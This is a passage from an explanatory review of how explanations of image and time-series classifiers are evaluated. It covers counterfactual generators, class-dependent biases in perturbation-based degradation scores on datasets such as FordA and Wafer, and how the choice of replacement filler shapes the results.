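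In another experiment, the classifier relied mainly on the brightness of the background behind a square. DiME flipped the classifier's prediction for 31.9% of the images, and SCE flipped it for all of them. By Bender and colleagues' measure, DiME never changed the background, while SCE nearly always did. Someone who saw only DiME's pictures would have missed the classifier's reliance on the background. So the choice of generator can determine what an explanation shows, even when the classifier and the images stay the same.

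### Realism and the classifier's shortcuts

A generator that makes only medically sensible changes can hide the shortcuts that an explanation should reveal. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual for "smiling" in which the mouth stays the same and a watermark becomes more visible. The paper calls this counterfactual "false" because the real cause of the label hasn't changed, but the counterfactual may still explain the classifier accurately.

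*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) avoids such cases by leaving the classifier out. Its generator learns what differs between images of healthy people and patients, and swaps only that. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) also aims for counterfactuals that show all the visible signs of a disease, including those a classifier doesn't need. Both aims make sense for studying a disease, but a method that doesn't use the classifier would produce the same image for a good classifier and for one that relies on watermarks, so it can't explain either one's predictions.

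In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) edit scans without a generator. For a scan classified as healthy, they find the most similar scan classified as diseased, and the smallest set of pixels in it that is enough for that classification. They then gradually move the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the prediction changes. Every change is therefore based on pixels that were already enough for the classifier to predict disease. The edited images were closer to the originals than images made by generators.

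Kelly and colleagues don't require the edited scan to look medically plausible, since an audit should find implausible changes that flip the diagnosis. But they find the smallest sufficient set by covering the rest of the scan with a constant value, usually zero, and the edited rectangle may also look unlike any real tissue. Even without a generator, the diagnosis could again flip because the image looks strange.

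## When the perturbation test itself favours one class

An erasure test can work for one of a classifier's classes and fail for another. Suppose a classifier reads a series of measurements and predicts class 1 if the series contains a bump and class 0 otherwise. Replacing the bump with zeros changes the prediction from class 1 to class 0. A class 0 series has no bump to remove, so zeroing any part of it doesn't change the prediction, and even a perfect explanation scores zero for class 0.

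*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) reports such imbalances in standard datasets. On some of them, nearly all of an explanation method's good average score came from one class.

### Scoring the bump

They used the degradation score, which Schulz and colleagues introduced together with IBA. The tester replaces the time steps of a series twice, once starting with those the explanation ranks highest and once starting with those it ranks lowest. If M_i and L_i are the predicted class's probabilities after i replacements in the two orders, the score for m replacements is

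DS = (1/m) Σ_i (L_i − M_i).

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if replacing the top-ranked steps does more damage, zero if the order makes no difference, and negative if the ranking seems to be reversed.

Say the bump covers two of ten time steps, and the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 90% with the whole bump, 50% with half of it and 10% with none. The tester follows a perfect explanation and replaces five of the ten steps with zeros.

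| Series | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 50%, then 10% four times | 90% throughout | 0.72 |
| Class 0 | 90% throughout | 90% throughout | 0 |

The average is 0.36. A class-blind method that always ranked the largest values first would get the same two scores, so a good average is no evidence of class sensitivity.

Using a different replacement value doesn't necessarily help. If the tester replaces time steps with the height of the bump instead of zero, a class 1 series keeps its bump whichever order the steps are replaced in. A class 0 series gains a bump wherever steps are replaced, so its prediction flips in either order, and both classes score about zero. The evidence for class 0 is that there is no bump anywhere, which a ranking of time steps can't express.

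A different replacement value can help if class 0 has a feature of its own. Suppose class 0 series contain a dip and the classifier treats a flat series as class 0. Zeroing the dip still doesn't change the prediction, but replacing it with a positive value removes the dip and pushes the prediction towards class 1.

### Four datasets and a penalty

Baer and colleagues used four datasets from a public archive of time series. FordA and FordB contain engine recordings, Wafer contains sensor readings from chip production, and ElectricDevices contains the electricity use of seven kinds of household device. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime, another convolutional network, on each dataset. They then explained the predicted class of 300 test series per class with the gradient, SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and occlusion.

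The six main replacement strategies were zeros, a local average, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, flipping the sign, and subtracting each value from the series' maximum. The researchers also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. They replaced 2% of the series at a time and stopped once they had replaced half of it.

To expose differences between classes, they subtracted a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the adjusted score is

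DS_c = mean DS − α · ½|DS₁ − DS₀|,

where DS₁ and DS₀ are the two class averages and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. They used α = 1. With equally many series in each class, the adjusted score is then simply the average of the worse class, because half the sum of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number. In the bump example it is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.

The table gives the results for occlusion on InceptionTime with zeros as the replacement.

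| Dataset | Classes | Time steps | Test accuracy | Mean score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 2 | 500 | 95.2% | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 2 | 500 | 84.9% | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 2 | 152 | 99.8% | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 96 | 70.2% | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, the two class averages must therefore be about 0.41 and 0. On Wafer they are about 0.54 and 0.02, so the lower average is nearly zero there too, although Baer and colleagues describe Wafer as generally more resilient to the penalty than the Ford datasets.

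ElectricDevices did better, partly because the penalty is weaker with more classes. The penalty is half the average difference in score over all pairs of classes. If six classes scored 0.6 and the seventh scored 0, the mean would be 0.51 and the adjusted score would still be 0.43, even though we would have learned nothing about the seventh class from the test.

The researchers also report that the strategies with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes. On FordA, zeros gave occlusion a mean of 0.205 and a gap of 0.412 between the classes, while uniform noise gave 0.019 and 0.038. The gap is about twice the mean in both cases because one class stays near zero and the mean is therefore about half the other class's score, so the reported pattern is partly arithmetic. A more informative result is that none of the six main strategies gave the worse class on FordA more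 than 0.002. On ElectricDevices, by contrast, the local average had both the best mean for occlusion (0.290) and the best adjusted score (0.229).

The penalty is a poor measure of explanation methods because it can reduce a perfect explanation's score to zero, as in the bump example. On FordA, the adjusted scores put SmoothGrad (0.001) above occlusion (−0.001), although for the class on which the test responds, SmoothGrad averages about 0.10 and occlusion about 0.41. The penalty is more useful as a warning that the test isn't working for every class.

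### What the classifier makes of the filler

Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns to associate some replacement values with a particular class. Filling in such a value then adds evidence for that class instead of removing it. They mention a comparison by Schlegel and Keim in which 16 replacement strategies changed the predicted label of at most about 60% of the series in most datasets. If a strategy can change the predicted label for only one of two equally common classes, it can change at most half of the labels.

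They didn't test this explanation directly, which would require giving the classifier a series made entirely of filler. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) did this with images. They gave a ResNet-50 pictures of pure filler, such as a single colour or random noise, and for most kinds of filler the network confidently predicted some class. Suppose a network gives a plain grey image a 60% probability of being a shower curtain. Greying out a photograph of a shower curtain may then never push that probability much below 60%, while greying out a photograph of a boxer can reduce the probability of "boxer" to almost nothing.

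Picard and colleagues didn't compare scores by class. A kind of filler that favours one or two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would hardly change the average, so the effect would be easy to miss, but it can remove half the signal when there are only two classes.

One proposed filler is an image designed for each network to bring the inputs of the last layer close to zero. This removes the evidence the network was trained to detect, but the last layer's constant terms still favour some classes over others. A bump detector would still correctly classify such an input as class 0. Blurring the image instead of covering it with one colour is also only a partial remedy. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blurring reduced the bias in ResNets but did not remove it.

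Picard and colleagues found that the filler also changed the ranking of more than 15 explanation methods on a deletion test. Even in a linear model, the best order for replacing features with zeros depends on each feature's weight times its value, which is what gradient times input computes. If the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that the plain gradient is then optimal, but their proof has the order backwards, because noise that is positive on average raises the score when added to features with positive weights.

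On Wafer, occlusion had a mean score of 0.278 on InceptionTime when the test perturbed inputs with zeros. With Gaussian noise, the same explanations of the same predictions scored −0.204. That would normally suggest that occlusion had ranked features in reverse order of importance, but nearly all of the negative score here came from one class, which averaged about −0.42, while the other averaged about 0.01.

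Replacing values with constants didn't solve the problem either. For occlusion on InceptionTime, the best adjusted score with a constant was 0.002 on FordA, 0.039 on FordB and 0.056 on Wafer. Negative constants often gave negative adjusted scores. One known cause of bias is that an important region can already match the filler, so replacing it changes nothing. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes this in a study of flood detection from radar images.

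### An independent comparison of 23 replacements

Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, also found that how well a replacement works can depend on the series' class. They tested 23 replacements and 12 attribution methods on five kinds of network and five datasets, including FordA, FordB and Wafer. Zeros, the series' own mean and a filter that exaggerates sudden changes worked best overall.

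The best replacement also depended on the network. On one set of heart recordings, zeros worked best for an Inception network, while copying the preceding stretch of the series worked best for a ResNet. Both networks used the same data, so the difference must come from what each had learned. A generator trained only on the data to produce realistic filler could therefore still work for one network and not another.

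They recommend using several varied replacements and taking a weighted average of the resulting rankings of explanation methods. Replacements that separate important from unimportant steps more clearly get more weight. This separation is measured by an index, which is the harmonic mean of two numbers. The first is the average degradation score, in which steps replaced earlier count more. The second is the share of series with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. A replacement's weight is the square of the highest index that any explanation method achieves with it.

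This weighting can favour a replacement that works for only one class. Suppose one replacement works well for one class and has no effect on the other, so half the series have positive scores and the rest score zero. The best method's average score is 0.36, and the index is 0.42. Another replacement gives every series in both classes a score of 0.2, and its index is 0.33. The first gets over one and a half times the weight of the second, though it provides no information about half the predictions. The index measures consistency across series, but the tester still has to look at the classes separately.

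### Synthetic series with known features

When the score differs between classes, the explanations might be better for one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* by building series in which they knew where the distinguishing feature was. Each series had 150 time steps of random noise, with a feature added in a randomly placed window. The feature was a constant shift in level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend.

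The two classes had the same type of feature. In four datasets, they differed only in its strength, which was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, they differed only in its length, which was 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0. The researchers again trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime, and explained their predictions with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Test accuracy was about 90% or higher except for one InceptionTime, which reached 72% on pulses of different strength.

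They computed degradation scores with zeros and with Gaussian noise, replacing as many steps as the feature was long. They also measured how well each explanation located the feature. Precision is the share of the highest-ranked steps that lie inside the window, and recall is the share of the window that those steps cover. Lowering the cut-off step by step gives a curve of precision against recall, and a larger area under the curve is better. A random ranking has an expected area of about p, the window's share of the series, so they rescaled the area to

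(area − p) / (1 − p).

A random ranking then scores about 0, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For a window of 60 steps, p is 0.4, so an area of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

Averaged over networks and explanation methods, this location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Both scores were higher for class 0 on the level shifts of different length, so they must have been higher for opposite classes in five datasets. Within a single class and dataset, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so even within one class the degradation score was a poor guide to whether an explanation had found the feature.

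Baer and colleagues conclude that explanation methods do seem to perform better on some classes than on others, because the location score also differs between classes. They also conclude that measuring the fall in the model's confidence shouldn't replace checking whether the explanation highlights the right place, because the two scores often disagree.

However, the networks differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The table gives results for occlusion, with zeros as the replacement value in the degradation score. Each cell lists class 0 first.

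| Feature and contrast | Network | Location score | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, strength | ResNet | 0.308, 0.681 | 0.561, 0.231 |
| Sine wave, strength | InceptionTime | 0.219, 0.681 | 0.417, 0.428 |
| Trend, strength | ResNet | 0.058, 0.058 | 0.336, 0.085 |
| Trend, strength | InceptionTime | 0.223, 0.348 | 0.027, 0.627 |
| Sine wave, length | ResNet | 0.304, 0.455 | 0.621, 0.019 |
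| Sine wave, length | InceptionTime | 0.312, 0.528 | 0.330, 0.362 |

For trends of different strength, the degradation score strongly favoured class 0 on the ResNet and class 1 on InceptionTime, with the same data, explanation method and replacement. InceptionTime behaved like the bump detector, since zeroing part of a strong trend makes it look weaker, while a weak trend still looks weak. With occlusion and zeros on InceptionTime, the two scores favoured the same class in six of the eight datasets. The contradiction therefore depends heavily on the network, which fits the idea that each network has its own default class for the filler.

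### Is the feature what the network uses?

As with the designed shapes in *AttributionLab*, the location score assumes that the network uses the whole feature the designer intended. Šimić and colleagues object that a well-trained model may need only a fraction of it. If a network relies on 6 of the window's 60 steps, an explanation that ranks those 6 first and the rest at random would describe the network well but have a location score of only about 0.2. Baer and colleagues think something like this happened with the level shifts, where the explanations seemed to focus on the points of change.

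The networks could also have used the noise outside the window to help tell the classes apart. The researchers standardised every series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stronger feature increases a series' original spread, so standardising shrinks the background noise more. When the classes differ in the strength of a level shift, the noise ends up with a standard deviation of about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. If a network used this difference, an accurate explanation would highlight steps outside the window.

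In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such series, Baer (2026) warns about this kind of shortcut, in which the signal's statistics differ systematically between classes. High accuracy alone can't rule it out. A tester could check by giving the network standardised series with the feature window cut out. If the network still predicted the classes better than chance, the window wouldn't be the full ground truth.

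### Reporting scores class by class

Baer and colleagues recommend reporting the scores for each class as well as the average. This needs no further runs of the model, and it matters most when the classes differ in size. In Wafer's test set, 89% of the series belong to one class. If the classes score 0.54 and 0.02, the average over the whole test set is about 0.48 when the larger class has the higher score and about 0.08 when the smaller one does, even though the explanations would be the same. The researchers avoided this by sampling equally from each class, but a tester who used the whole test set would not.

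They also recommend using several replacement strategies, including ones that push predictions towards different classes. A tester could choose these by first classifying inputs made only of filler. If every kind of filler produces class 0, the erasure test can provide little evidence about explanations of class 0, and the tester should report that instead of including the zeros in an average.

A gap between classes alone doesn't show that an explanation method is worse for one of them, because the classifier may assign the filler to one class, or one class may have no local evidence to remove. To attribute the gap to the method, testers need independent knowledge of what the model uses, as they have for the hand-built colour-counting network. The average confidence drops in the CASE study combine all the classes, so they don't show such gaps.

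None of these steps tests class sensitivity, because the tester still explains only the predicted class. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German research centre, includes a variant that scores the explanations of every class for each input. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the tester would erase the pixels that the "dog" map ranks highest and measure the probability of "dog", then do the same for "cat". A class-blind method would rank the same pixels highest both times, so it should do badly on at least one of the two classes if the animals are in different places. The results would still depend on the filler, so the tester would have to report them by class here too.

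Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the class effect on images or tables by early December 2026. The closest work is *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), which examines a classifier that combines two kinds of microscope image of rock samples. It measures how the effect of replacing either kind of image varies by class, and scores five attribution methods on a deletion test. These analyses are separate, so they don't show whether the deletion scores favour some classes.

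Other recent image studies treat the choice of filler as a problem but don't focus on classes. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, accept erasure scores for medical images only as complementary evidence, because the results depend on the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses insertion and deletion curves to compare methods, but measures how the scores change with the replacement values. The original datasets also remain in use. *GRAIL* (2026) evaluates a new explanation method on InceptionTime classifiers for FordA and Wafer, among other datasets. Neither FordA nor Wafer has annotated regions that could show whether a low score for one class comes from the explanation or from the test.
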